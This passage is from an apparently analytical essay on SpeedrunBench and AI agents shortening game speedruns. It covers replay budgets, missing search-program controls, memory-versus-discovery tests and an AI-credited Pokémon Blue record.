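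*Super Mario Land* is better evidence that extra replays can do more than this. GLM 5.2 finished 521 frames ahead of the best run any model wrote from scratch.

Fujinuma and colleagues concluded in the draft that the number of tests matters more than the choice of model. This is true of the seeded *SuperTux* runs, where the scorer changed the times by a factor of four or five, while times differed by about 20% between models that had a scorer. It doesn't hold if the from-scratch runs are included, because in those runs a good model did about as well without the scorer as with it.

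The only description of what an agent changed in the runs with a scorer is in a note on the draft's *SuperTux* chart. According to the note, one big drop came from cutting ten of the seed's failed lives. This was a sensible edit, but it doesn't prove that the agent reasoned its way there, because a program that deleted pieces of the trace at random might also find it.

### Where did 220,000 replays come from?

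The October paper reports that GLM 5.2 evaluated about 220,000 traces on *Super Mario Land* over roughly 114 hours. But 200 turns with 200 replays each come to only 40,000.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The September draft gives a limit of 200 replays per turn in the text, but the number is listed as unlimited in the caption under the charts. The *Super Mario Land* run most likely had no limit. Its chart stops at turn 100, so it would have averaged 2,200 replays per turn if it ended there, or 1,100 if it went on to turn 200. The caption also covers the *SuperTux* runs, so it's unclear whether those stayed within 200 replays per turn.

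The agent that came closest to a record, in *Super Mario Land*, may have had more than five times the stated budget.

The agent ran 220,000 replays in 114 hours, testing a trace every 1.9 seconds on average. A trace of that level has more than 2,000 inputs. A language model can't think about a change and write out a new trace that fast, so GLM 5.2 almost certainly wrote a program that generated candidates and sent them to the scorer. Its harness, Opencode, is a coding agent, so writing such a program would have been natural.

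If that is what happened, an ordinary search program did most of the trying, while the model designed the program, chose what it should vary, and changed it when it stopped making progress. That could still be a real contribution. The paper doesn't report how many of the candidates came from the program or how often the model rewrote it, though the logs would contain both.

### The missing control

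The obvious control is a search program without a language model, given the same seed and the same number of replays. Fujinuma and colleagues didn't run one, although they used breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones, to script some of their seeds. Without this control, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models' ideas.

On *SuperTux*, even a very simple program might do well. The seed is 9,498 frames long and contains many failed lives. If every life begins with the level in its original state, the inputs of the final, successful life would work on their own. The program could look for them without detecting deaths, by deleting everything before frame 2, then everything before frame 3, and so on, and replaying what remains each time. This would take at most 9,498 replays, or 48 turns at 200 replays per turn.

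This program would fail if the character restarted from a checkpoint halfway through the level, or if enemies moved differently after a restart. It also couldn't improve the final life, which would take a more careful search. Still, it shows that an agent with 40,000 replays doesn't need much insight to escape a bad seed.

The maze game *Astray* would be a good place to try a stronger search program. According to the September draft, the maze is small enough for a computer to find near-optimal solutions, so both the agent and the search program could be compared with a known answer. In one version of the task, agents without a scorer could still load the maze and simulate it themselves, so taking away the scorer doesn't always prevent repeated trying.

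The closest thing to the missing control comes from outside games. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used autoresearch, the program that inspired SpeedrunBench's editing loop. Language-model agents and older search methods had the same computing budget to tune the settings used to train a small language model, such as the size of each training step. One of the older methods, CMA-ES, samples settings at random, then adjusts the distribution it samples from towards the settings that did best.

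When all the methods chose from the same fixed list of settings, the older ones consistently beat the agents, which had trouble keeping track of what earlier trials had shown. When the agents could edit the training code freely, larger models became competitive. The best method was a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES passes a language model the centre, size and shape of its current cloud of settings. Even with a 0.8-billion-parameter language model, the hybrid beat every method that used only one of the two.

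Tuning a few settings is a much smaller problem than editing thousands of button presses, so the result may not hold for speedruns. Still, it suggests that a search program would probably match or beat the agents at fine adjustments, like moving a jump by two frames. The agents would have their best chance with changes that are hard to list in advance, such as writing an entirely new route.

A fair control would also need a definition of "the same budget". An agent spends much of its time thinking, so in 114 hours a search program could probably replay far more than 220,000 traces. Allowing each the same number of replays favours the agent, because its thinking time isn't counted, while allowing each the same number of hours favours the search program. It would be best to report both comparisons.

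Keeping the search program running until it matches the agent's time would be even more useful. If the program needs 100 times as many replays as the agent, the agent's ideas reduced the replays needed on that level by a factor of 100, but if it needs about the same number, the ideas didn't help, however clever the agent's explanations sound. A person has to design the search program, while an agent may design its own, so researchers should also report the human effort.

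### Search without a language model

Search programs were finding strange ways to play games well before language models could play at all. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that dates from the 1970s. The network has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. In each round, the method does the following:

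1. It makes 798 copies of θ and adds different random noise εᵢ to each.
2. It plays a game with every copy and ranks the copies by score.
3. It keeps the noise from the best 50 and moves θ in their average direction, giving the highest-ranked copies the most weight:

θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here σ sets the size of the changes and the w's are the weights. The procedure does not represent any rules of the game or reasons for acting.

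In *Q\*bert*, where a character hops around a pyramid of platforms, the method found two odd ways to score. In one, the character jumps off the platform when an enemy is right beside it. The enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points to regain the life the character lost, so the character can keep repeating the trick. In the other, the character finishes the first level and then hops about seemingly at random. The platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million, without the game moving on to the next level.

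Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't explain why the game does this. The blinking platforms are a new mechanic by the definition in "What counts as a new strategy", at least for the system that found them. They show that a search can find a new mechanic without anybody understanding it.

The bug turned up in only one of three training runs, and the network from that run got a low score in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts. This unreliability wouldn't matter much for a tool-assisted speedrun, because the author needs only one sequence of inputs that works from a fixed start. But somebody who wanted to use the bug in another level, or teach it to a live runner, would have to find out how it works.

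The search was also very large, since a thousand rounds would take about 800,000 games, 20 times as many as 200 turns of 200 replays. It often got stuck. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, most runs learned to sit at the bottom of the sea and shoot until the oxygen ran out. Something quite similar happened to the agents with the slow *SuperTux* seed.

### Remembering where the search has been

Random trying works especially badly in games where the player must do many things right before earning any reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of keys, ladders and traps, several classical planning programs scored zero, according to *Go-Explore* (2019). The method in that paper did much better, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) later extended it.

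Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, along with the inputs that led to each. It picks a promising place, returns to it by restoring a saved state, and then plays random inputs from there. It adds any new place it reaches to the archive, and if it finds a better path to a known place, for example a shorter one, it replaces the old path. A tool-assisted speedrunner uses save states in a similar way but doesn't choose inputs at random.

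The program can't store every state separately, so it groups similar ones into cells. In the basic version, two states share a cell if shrunken images of their screens look alike. This version's search alone found runs with better-than-human scores on all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. A second stage trained neural networks on the best runs so that the networks could handle small random disturbances.

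With the basic cells, the trained networks averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. When people told the program to group states by room, position, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

That is a 40-fold improvement from telling the program which facts about the game matter. The inputs were still random, but a person had done some of the reasoning beforehand. If a language model could choose those facts for a game it hadn't seen, it would be contributing strategy without choosing any button presses.

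Go-Explore's record was for score rather than speed, and it came partly from surviving for a very long time. Without the usual limit of 400,000 frames, one network often passed 40 million points. But the method also keeps shorter paths when it finds them, which would suit speedrunning well.

Speedrunners now have search programs of their own. According to TASVideos, eien86 has released a version of one, Jaffar, that works with several consoles, including the NES, and that others can extend to new ones. It is hard to learn. The site has accepted a 10:56.12 run of *Arkanoid*, a bat-and-ball game, that eien86 made with a bot.

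The notes on TASVideos compare two bots for a game of this kind. The earlier bot used a much faster rewrite of the game and considered only the eight angles at which the ball can travel. Its search took a year on a six-core machine. The newer bot allowed any bat position when the ball was within reach, cut down the other choices, and took a month on 64 cores. The total computing time was about the same, 72 core-months against 64. eien86 thought combining the two approaches might even lead to an optimal run.

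A TASVideos forum member wrote that another search program, Scattershot, "absolutely rolled" the people making tool-assisted runs of Whomp's Fortress, a level in *Super Mario 64*. The remark is casual and covers only one level, but it means that the control SpeedrunBench lacks would be a serious competitor, and that people have already built most of it for some games.

### Proposing and testing outside games

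The loop in SpeedrunBench is also useful for problems outside games. The closest example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the least time. By May 2025, a series of 21 records had cut the time from 45 minutes to about three. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 19 of the steps between records into tasks. An agent gets the training code of one record and has to match the speed of the next. It may also get hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like the ones in research papers.

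The agents of 2025 struggled to make improvements work even when detailed hints described them and left nothing to discover. Making a known idea work is also a large part of what speedrunners do.

Models have since become much better at this kind of work. In Prime Intellect's 2026 test on the same competition, the best model closed most of the gap the leaderboard measures, although the two tests involve different tasks. That model may also have read about some of the improvements. This is less of a concern when the target is a result nobody has achieved before.

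AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced such results. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. AlphaEvolve stores many versions with their scores, shows some of the better ones to a language model, and asks for changes. It then runs the new versions and keeps the good ones. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's 1969 method. In their September draft, Fujinuma and colleagues compare speedrunning to lowering this kind of upper bound.

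AlphaEvolve's developers also tested which parts of the system mattered. The system did worse when they always gave the model the original program instead of the best versions so far, and when they used only a smaller model. So both the accumulated trials and the quality of the proposals contributed. SpeedrunBench could run similar tests with fairly few resources, but they would still not include the comparison with a search that has no language model.

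In 2026, AI also solved many famous open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, the kind of result that repeated trying seems best suited to finding. The others suggest that current models can contribute much more than a large number of guesses. The closest equivalent to a speedrun record is the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich the curve's rational solutions are. AI-assisted searches raised it from at least 29 to at least 32 using a technique from 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). As with a speedrun, a new record is a proven bound, and nobody knows whether the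 rank has a limit.

### What these tasks share with speedrunning

Success in mathematics or programming carries over to speedrunning only where the tasks are alike. The tasks differ in how exactly results are checked, how much time and computing each trial takes, and what the agent has to write.

| Task | Check | Cost of a trial | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening a speedrun | Exact frame count | About 2 seconds in GLM 5.2's long run | Button presses, or a program that generates them |
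| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time and quality, which vary slightly between runs | About 3 minutes on eight high-end chips in May 2025 | Code |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix problem | Exact count of multiplications | Up to hours of computing | Code |
| Proving an open conjecture | Exact once the proof is in formal language, but only right or wrong | Cheap to check, expensive to write | Mathematics |

On the first two points, speedrunning is the most convenient of the four. The same trace always gives the same time, so an agent can trust a gain of one frame, whereas a slightly faster training run may just have been lucky. At GLM 5.2's rate, 200 game replays take about six minutes, while 200 three-minute training runs would take ten hours. A speedrun's score can also improve a little at a time. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so a mathematician or a model has to judge whether a failed proof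 was close.

Fast, exact checking makes a task easier for both language models and ordinary search. The missing control probably matters more for speedrunning than for theorem proving because random changes to a speedrun sometimes save frames, whereas nobody can find a long proof by changing symbols at random.

Speedrunning differs most from the other tasks in what the agent has to write. Language models have read a great deal of code and mathematics, often with explanations of why each step is there. A list of button presses such as "Right, Right, Right and Jump" doesn't include the reason for each press. The same jump may clear a pit in one place and hit an enemy in another, and the list doesn't show which.

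Access to the game's code could close much of this gap. *SuperTux* is open source, so an agent could in principle read how fast the character accelerates and what happens when it touches a wall, and work out a trick before trying it. That would be the clearest example of an agent reasoning from the game's mechanics to an improvement, especially if it wrote down its prediction first and needed only a few replays to confirm it.

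The programs that agents write to generate traces would also help distinguish strategy from repeated trying. A script that tries every possible frame for every jump is mostly repeated trying, while one that tests three frames around a particular collision, with a comment explaining why, contains an idea that a person can read and check. SpeedrunBench saves the frame counts, but the scripts would be more useful for making this distinction.

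## Telling discovery from recall of known routes

Even a script with a sensible comment doesn't show where its idea came from. Suppose an agent working on the invented level from the introduction writes a script that tries Jump on frames 59, 60 and 61, and explains in a comment that the character may pop through the wall. The agent may have worked this out from the game, or it may have read about the bug in training or a few minutes earlier.

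### Memory, lookup and inference

A good move can come from three sources:

- memory: the model learned the move in training, for instance from a walkthrough or a forum post
- lookup: the agent opened a document during the task that already contained the move
- inference: the agent derived the move from the game's rules or from what happened when it played

An agent can infer a trick from a game's code without looking it up. For example, if it reads the collision code and notices what happens on the frame when the character reaches the wall, it has inferred the trick, because the code contains only the rules. But if a programmer left a comment there describing the bug, the agent has looked it up.

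Most runs mix recall, lookup and testing, though a particular move often comes from only one of them. In *Pokémon*, an agent might remember the order of the towns, look up where an item is, and find the quickest way round a trainer by testing.

### Why famous games are hard to judge

Players of *Super Mario Bros.* have written down their tricks and why they work. A model trained on those discussions can explain a trick convincingly without having worked it out, so an explanation in the agent's notes is weak evidence that the agent inferred it.

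A model also knows general facts about games, for example that characters in old platformers can sometimes clip into walls. Human speedrunners know this too, so a discovery should be disqualified only if the model had already encountered the same trick in the same game.

Mistakes can be better evidence of memory than successes. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing *Pokémon*, confused two versions of the game and expected to need tea where its version requires soda. Nothing in the version it was playing would have suggested tea.

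An agent that knows a trick still has to find the right timing. It might have read in a forum post that the player should jump just before the pipe, which leaves perhaps 20 frames to try. If a level has four such tricks and the run fails unless all of them work, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations of timings. If the agent learns how far each failed run got, it can find the timings one at a time in at most 80 tries, as long as the tricks don't affect each other.

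An agent's failure to use a known trick, such as the *Mario Kart 64* shortcut, therefore doesn't prove that the trick was absent from the model's training data. Performing a known trick takes some work, even though it isn't a discovery.

### The Pokémon and Tuxemon pair

Comparing models' performance on a famous game and an obscure one of the same kind is one way to test for recall. Fujinuma and colleagues did this with *Pokémon* and its open-source counterpart, *Tuxemon*. They gave the same ten models a working trace of each game and 200 turns to shorten it, without a scorer.

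| | *Pokémon* | *Tuxemon* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the seed | Claude Opus 5's live run, with two blackouts | A scripted route |
| Length of the seed | 160,021 frames | 105,400 frames |
| Goal | Win the first badge | Reach the first gym |
| Largest gain | Under 1% | 6.9% (GLM 5.3) |
| Models that never submitted a working trace | None | Four of ten |

Grok 4.6 came second on *Tuxemon* with a gain of 5.9%. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two games was −0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one, which they say is consistent with popular games being in the training data.

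Ten models are too few to show whether the two games rank models similarly. If the two rankings were unrelated, ten models would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 60% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.7 to 0.5, so the games might rank models in fairly similar or nearly opposite orders. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 reliably would take about 30 models.

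The rankings are also unreliable. On *Pokémon*, each of the ten models had one run and all finished within 1,600 frames of the seed, so a second run could easily change the order. On *Tuxemon*, four models never reached the gym, and there is no obvious way to rank them.

A bigger sample wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that contamination doesn't clearly predict a low correlation. If every model had read the same *Pokémon* guides, memory might help them all equally and leave their order unchanged. If the better models also remembered more, the correlation could even be high. A result supports contamination only to the extent that contamination makes it more likely:

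odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if contaminated) ÷ P(result if not contaminated)

Here the two probabilities seem to be about the same, so the odds should hardly move.

In the September draft of the paper, Fujinuma and colleagues reported a best gain of 24.4% on *Pokémon* and 5.9% on *Tuxemon*. They described *Tuxemon*, the more obscure game, as generally harder, noted that the ranking had changed, and inferred that popular games were in the training data. In the October version, the larger gain was on *Tuxemon*, but they drew the same inference. The gains therefore don't support that conclusion, and the rankings are too noisy to support it alone.

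Several differences between the games other than fame could explain the results. The *Pokémon* seed contains lost battles, which are hard to cut, while the *Tuxemon* seed follows a script, so its waste is probably of another kind. A *Pokémon* run also has to win the gym battle at the end, while a *Tuxemon* run only has to reach the gym. The four models that never reached the *Tuxemon* gym had a working trace, so apparently every edit they tried broke it. This suggests *Tuxemon* traces break more easily when edited, which depends on the game's engine.

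*Tuxemon* isn't completely unfamiliar either. Its code is on GitHub and may well be in the training data of models trained on public code. Fujinuma and colleagues estimate that the game appears less in training data, but they don't measure this for any of the models. A model could have learned the rules of *Tuxemon* from its code without training on a fast route.

The pair is better evidence about discovery than about contamination. GLM 5.3 cut about 7,300 frames in a game with few published routes to recall, so it probably found at least some of those cuts itself. Saying more would require looking at what it cut, since skipping an optional fight, for example, would be a modest find.

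### Measuring memory directly

A better approach is to measure what each model has memorized and check whether the models that have memorized more also play better. *LMGAME-BENCH* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) does this for two of its six games.

Hu and colleagues shuffled screenshots of level 1-1 of *Super Mario Bros.* and asked the models to put them in order. Only a few models did moderately well, and their scores on this task didn't correlate significantly with how far they got in the game. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models relied on what they could see and not on a memorised sequence.

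Hu and colleagues compared the models' output for *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game played mostly through text, with transcripts that fans had published. Models whose output was closer to the transcripts tended to score higher, as would be expected if they were recalling the text. The researchers then masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason through their answers. After these changes, the correlation disappeared, and the models' ranking instead followed judges' ratings of their reasoning.

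The *Ace Attorney* result is much stronger evidence than the *Pokémon* and *Tuxemon* correlation, because it links a measure of memory to performance and shows what happens when memory becomes less useful. It isn't conclusive, because Hu and colleagues changed three things at once, and the requirement to reason could have reordered the models even if none had seen a transcript.

The shuffled-screenshot test is less informative about speedrunning, because a model may be unable to put pictures of level 1-1 in order and still have learned from text that the flagpole glitch exists. Hu and colleagues deliberately ignored such knowledge, including the fact that a "?" block may contain a mushroom, because it doesn't help predict the next screenshot, but it can matter a great deal to a speedrunner.

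They didn't run these checks on *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and *Sokoban*, reasoning that these games have so many possible positions that overlap with the training data is negligible. That is reasonable for *Tetris*, where the pieces arrive in a different order each time. The argument wouldn't work for speedruns, because even a game with a huge number of states can have a best route that fits into two sentences.

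The same method would be easy to apply to SpeedrunBench. Researchers could ask each model to write down, without playing, the fastest route to the first *Pokémon* badge, and an expert could grade the answers. If the models with better answers also saved more frames, memory could plausibly explain their savings.

### Altered levels and rules

Another option is to change the famous game so that memorised answers no longer work. Testers could move a wall, swap two item locations, or remove a well-known glitch and add a new one elsewhere. If an agent keeps trying the old glitch, it is relying on memory. It can't have memorised the new one, so it would have to discover it.

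Altering a level keeps most of the game the same, which avoids many of the differences that spoil the comparison between *Pokémon* and *Tuxemon*. But agents may do worse on the altered version because it is harder, so people should play both versions too. If people need 10% more time on the altered level and the agent needs 80% more, the agent probably relied on memory in the original.

The change also has to affect the strategy. Mirroring a level, so that the exit is on the left, breaks a memorised input trace, but a model could repair the trace by swapping Left and Right. New colours and names disguise the game but leave its best route intact, so they only test whether the model recognises the game.

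An altered level has no speedrunning history, so a good result there shows that the agent can find tricks. A serious limitation is that the result doesn't show whether the agent discovered the trick in the original game, because an agent that can find tricks may still have remembered that one.

### Withheld documents

One way to measure lookup is to run the same agent with and without the documents. SpeedrunBench includes one such experiment, on the maze game *Astray*. The models had 50 turns and no scorer, and they worked both from scratch and from a 1,697-frame seed. In one condition, the agent could not access the game, a browser or the documentation, so it could learn about the maze only from the verdicts on its traces. In the other, it could open the game and its documentation, which also let it load and simulate the maze.

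In the first condition, GPT-5.6-sol took 2,338 frames from scratch, 38% more than the seed. It still found a way through a maze it couldn't see. Each model ran only once in each cell, so a difference between conditions for any single model could be luck.

Even with more runs, *Astray* couldn't separate lookup from inference, because an agent that opens the files can both read the documentation and test paths as often as it likes on its own copy of the maze. A clearer version would compare agents given only the documentation, only a simulator, both, or neither. None of these conditions would rule out memory, since a model without the documentation still has what it learned from similar documents in training.

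GPT-6 Astra's run in *World of Warcraft* is a good example of lookup. Downing (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* that the model, which never saw the screen, cleared the orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying. 克雷西 (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* that the agent played on a private server through an open-source program, agent-wow, and followed the game by reading 28 types of server message. It took quest information from the server's database files, which list each quest's requirements, its prerequisite quests, and the coordinates of the relevant characters. The developer compared this to a person spending hours on Wowhead, a popular *World of Warcraft* guide site, except that the model went straight to the original data.

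The agent didn't look everything up. When it found that its tools couldn't plan a path, it wrote a program to do so from the server's navigation files (also reported by 林, 2026, in *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區*). Before entering the last cave, it learned new skills from a trainer and accepted both of the cave's quests so that it needed only one trip. According to 克雷西, the prompt mentioned neither idea, and the model inferred both from the quest data and the characters' positions.

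That may be right, but a short prompt doesn't rule out memory. People have been writing advice for this zone since 2004, and a guide writer would recommend combining quests that take place in the same cave. The run would look much the same whether the agent discovered the route or recalled it.

The agent also walked through several places where there should have been a wall. The navigation files marked them as passable, and the game didn't stop the character. The developer regards this as exploiting a bug, but the agent was only following its planned path and didn't know the bug was there. This is closer to the accidental crash in *The Lost Levels* than to the later work people did to turn that crash into a skip. The bug may also be in the private server or in agent-wow, in which case players of the original game couldn't use it.

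### Games that nobody has played before

A new game is the best protection against both memory and lookup, because nobody has written about it. In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions on which Karten tried Continual Harness. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the benchmark tests whether agents can adapt to new environments on the fly. The score also depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so finishing every level with many wasted actions isn't enough for a high score.

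Scores have risen very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official leaderboard | 1.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs | Winning entry in the competition | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Harness from the model's provider | 100% |

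The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That test cost $26,000 and used the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but shows to the companies' models during testing. The Standard harness lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses as it plays. The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The competition entries had to run offline, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the large commercial models.

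The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows again how much a harness can matter. Low reasoning effort probably doesn't explain the lower score, since EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that ARC Prize used the maximum effort for it. The model matters too, because a harness can't learn a game without a capable model inside it, and 62.7% was already about 40 times Claude Opus 4.8's score in June. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore gives the harness too much credit.

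These results weaken Togelius's claim that language models can't learn games they haven't seen. With a suitable harness, the best models now learn small new games about as efficiently as people do, so memory doesn't explain all their success in games.

These results don't show that models can outdo speedrunners. The people who set the baseline were playing the games for the first time, and nobody has spent years looking for glitches in them. Any new game rules out recall because it has no history, but that also means it has no human record worth beating.

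A contest could provide both. A developer could make a new game and give it to a group of experienced speedrunners for three months, with nothing published, then give it to an agent that hasn't seen what they found. Any trick that only the agent found would be a real discovery, at least relative to three months of skilled work. This would be much less impressive than finding a trick that players had missed in 40 years of *Super Mario Bros.*, but there would be far less doubt about where the trick came from.

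### Searching for prior art

For an existing game, somebody has to check whether people already knew the trick. The search should cover published runs, their submission notes, unfinished runs, forums, chat servers and videos, in every language with an active community for the game. It should also include failed ideas, because a search of the runs alone would miss HappyLee's unused idea for 4-2.

If the search finds the trick, people already knew it; otherwise it is more likely to be new, though a player may have shown it on a stream years ago without naming it. Asking a few long-time players takes little time and probably turns up a lot of what a text search misses.

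Comparing input traces can expose copying when two runs share a long identical stretch, but different traces don't prove different strategies. The comparison should count input changes rather than frames, because any two *Mario* runs will both hold Right for long periods. If two runs share 200 button changes on exactly the same frames, one almost certainly comes from the other.

A model also can't recall a trick that people found after its training data ends. The discovery of the skip in *The Lost Levels* began with a crash in March 2025, so a model with older training data could be tested on whether it can find the skip in the unmodified game without internet access. If it succeeded, it would have rediscovered something that experts had missed for decades. The newest models may have been trained on descriptions of this skip, so the test works best with a newly found trick and a model whose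 training had already ended.

### Reading the agent's logs

A complete log of every document the agent opened, every command it ran and every trace it tested is the best evidence of whether it looked the trick up. The log also shows the order of events. If the agent wrote "the character should pass through if Jump lands on the frame of contact" and then confirmed it in three replays, that looks like inference or memory. If it made 5,000 random changes before writing an explanation, it found the trick by trial and error.

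The logs can't show whether a model deduced a trick or remembered it. Recall leaves no entry, and the model's written reasoning can describe a remembered trick as a new deduction. That reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

### Judging a claimed discovery

None of these tests is enough alone, but together they can settle many cases. Suppose the best known human run of the invented level is the clean jump in 100 frames. An agent submits the 80-frame run with the wall glitch, and its developers announce a discovery. The results below are also invented.

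1. **Check the run.** The judges replay the trace on an unmodified copy of the game, under the rules of the category. It takes 80 frames.
2. **Describe the strategy.** They list the key events and mechanics, as in "What counts as a new strategy", and find one mechanic that no known run uses. When they remove the Jump on frame 60, the character stays at the wall, so the whole gain depends on it.
3. **Search for prior art.** They find a post from 2019 by a player who once fell through a wall in this level and couldn't repeat it. Nobody replied.
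4. **Read the logs.** The agent opened the collision code but no guides or forums, and it had no internet access. That rules out lookup.
5. **Test the model's memory.** The judges ask the same model, in 100 fresh sessions without tools, how to get past the wall quickly. It suggests jumping on contact in 12 of them. They then ask about a similar level that doesn't exist, and it makes the same suggestion in 11. The model seems to be making a general guess about platformers, not recalling the post.
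6. **Change the trick.** They build a version in which the character passes through only if the player presses Down two frames after contact. The agent finds this in eight of ten attempts, after an average of 12 replays.
7. **Compare with plain search.** A program that adds one press of one of four buttons on one of 80 frames has 320 candidates, so it needs about 160 replays on average. The agent's ideas cut the number of replays by a factor of about 13.

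It is fair to conclude that the agent inferred a working method, unused in any known run, for producing an effect that one person had reported in a 2019 post. Saying that an AI discovered the glitch would therefore give the agent slightly too much credit.

The made-up level in step 5 is easy to leave out, but without it, 12 mentions in 100 sessions would look like memory. Step 6 matters most when the agent succeeded only once, since even a program that presses buttons at random will occasionally trigger a glitch.

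Other patterns of results lead to different conclusions:

| Prior art | Sign of memory in step 5 | Finds the changed trick | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | Yes | No | Recall |
| Full description | Yes | Yes | Can infer such tricks, but may have recalled this one |
| Full description | No | Yes | Rediscovery, new to the agent but not to people |
| None | No | Yes | Discovery by inference |
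| None | No | No | New to people, but perhaps a lucky find |

The order of the steps saves effort. The first three need only the input file and people who know the game, and many claims will probably fail at that stage. The later steps need the logs, access to the same model and someone who can modify the game. If the developers release only the input file, as often happens with human runs, the judges can establish that the run is faster and that no known run uses its strategy, but not whether the agent remembered the strategy, looked it up or worked it out. The same limit applies to the *Pokémon Blue* run reported in December 2026.

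## The AI-made Pokémon Blue record

In December 2026, a tool-assisted run credited to "Latiel/Claude" finished *Pokémon Blue* without glitches in 1:28:24.727, about four seconds faster than the best run people had made. The source is まみむめRTA's *ツールアシストの真髄か倫理の崩壊か？* (2026), an article on a Japanese speedrunning news site. The person who posted the run says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, beat the glitchless tool-assisted record for *Red*, *Blue* and *Yellow* at the request of a friend who had never speedrun any game.

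The article ends with a note that AI wrote nearly all of it, and its only listed source is a Reddit thread, so it is a lead rather than a reliable account. But its main details fit what people wrote on TASVideos years earlier. The record there was 1:28:28.80, so the new run is 4.07 seconds faster, or about 243 frames. In 2021, players had already discussed the most important change.

### How people had lowered the record

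Glitches that corrupt the save data can end *Pokémon Blue* in less than a minute of in-game time, according to TASVideos (2024). TASVideos' *Game Version #9* lists a run by CasualPokePlayer that uses a "game end glitch" and takes 10:02.75.

In a glitchless run, the player has to play through the game. *Submission #6656* (TiKevin83, 2020) follows the live runners' definition, which forbids major glitches but allows those that a live player can't avoid. One of these is the "Gen 1 miss", in which a move that should always hit misses one time in 256. The rules also let players exploit a few oversights by the designers, for example by using a Poké Doll to get past a ghost.

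TiKevin83 had already made a run of 1:29:53 and improved it by 1,051 frames, mostly in battles. The biggest saving, about six seconds, came against Koga, the poison gym leader. The player uses an item to restore Nidoking's moves while Koga's Pokémon blows itself up, and the explosion misses. The run also saved time by cutting a turn in Viridian Forest and waiting less for good luck on Route 3.

These battles need a lot of luck. The fight against Sabrina, another gym leader, depends on six events with chances of 1 in 2, 1 in 4, 1 in 64 and, for the other three, 1 in 6. All six would happen together about once in 110,000 tries. Some of this work was already automated in 2020, when a bot developed by Stringflow found two of the wild encounters near the start. TiKevin83 states on TASVideos that the run wouldn't have been possible without that set-up.

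TiKevin83 also caught a different flying Pokémon, Pidgey, much earlier in the game. After the fight with Brock, the first gym leader, the new run was 837 frames behind the old one, most likely because the catch had already taken time. The new run made up the loss later, and the change saved about three seconds overall.

The next improvement was much larger. TiKevin83 had relied on Nidoking throughout, but in May 2021 MrWint submitted a run that used Clefable in the middle of the game and Tauros at the end. About a week later, MrWint's *Submission #7138* dropped Clefable as well and used the starting Pokémon, Squirtle, until the Safari Zone, where the player catches Tauros. MrWint had earlier dismissed this route as slower, but reconsidered it when a player called gifvex suggested it, and found a miscalculation.

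Squirtle makes several fights slower. Its evolved form needs an extra turn against the rival's Ivysaur and another against Surge's Raichu, and it struggles in Pokémon Tower. But the runner doesn't have to catch a Clefairy, and stops using Squirtle before it would need new moves for the late game. Anyone who compared the two routes one fight at a time would probably have rejected the Squirtle route, even though it is faster overall.

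| Run | Time | Gain on the run before |
|---|---|---|
| TiKevin83, 2019 | 1:29:53 | – |
| TiKevin83, March 2020 | 1:29:35.61 | about 18 s |
| MrWint, May 2021, with Clefable (never published) | about 1:28:44 | about 52 s |
| MrWint, June 2021, with Squirtle | 1:28:28.80 | 15 s |
| Latiel/Claude, December 2026 | 1:28:24.727 | 4.07 s |

### A Rattata instead of a Pikachu

The change that Claude made near the start concerns a trick called red bar. When a Pokémon's health is low enough that

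current HP × 48 ÷ maximum HP < 10

its health bar turns red and an alarm sounds. A Pokémon with a maximum of 24 HP has to be at 4 or below. The alarm cancels other sounds that the game would otherwise stop to play. In trainer battles, this saves 2.5 seconds every time a Pokémon gains a level and 40 frames every time one faints. Runners therefore keep their main Pokémon almost dead for much of the game.

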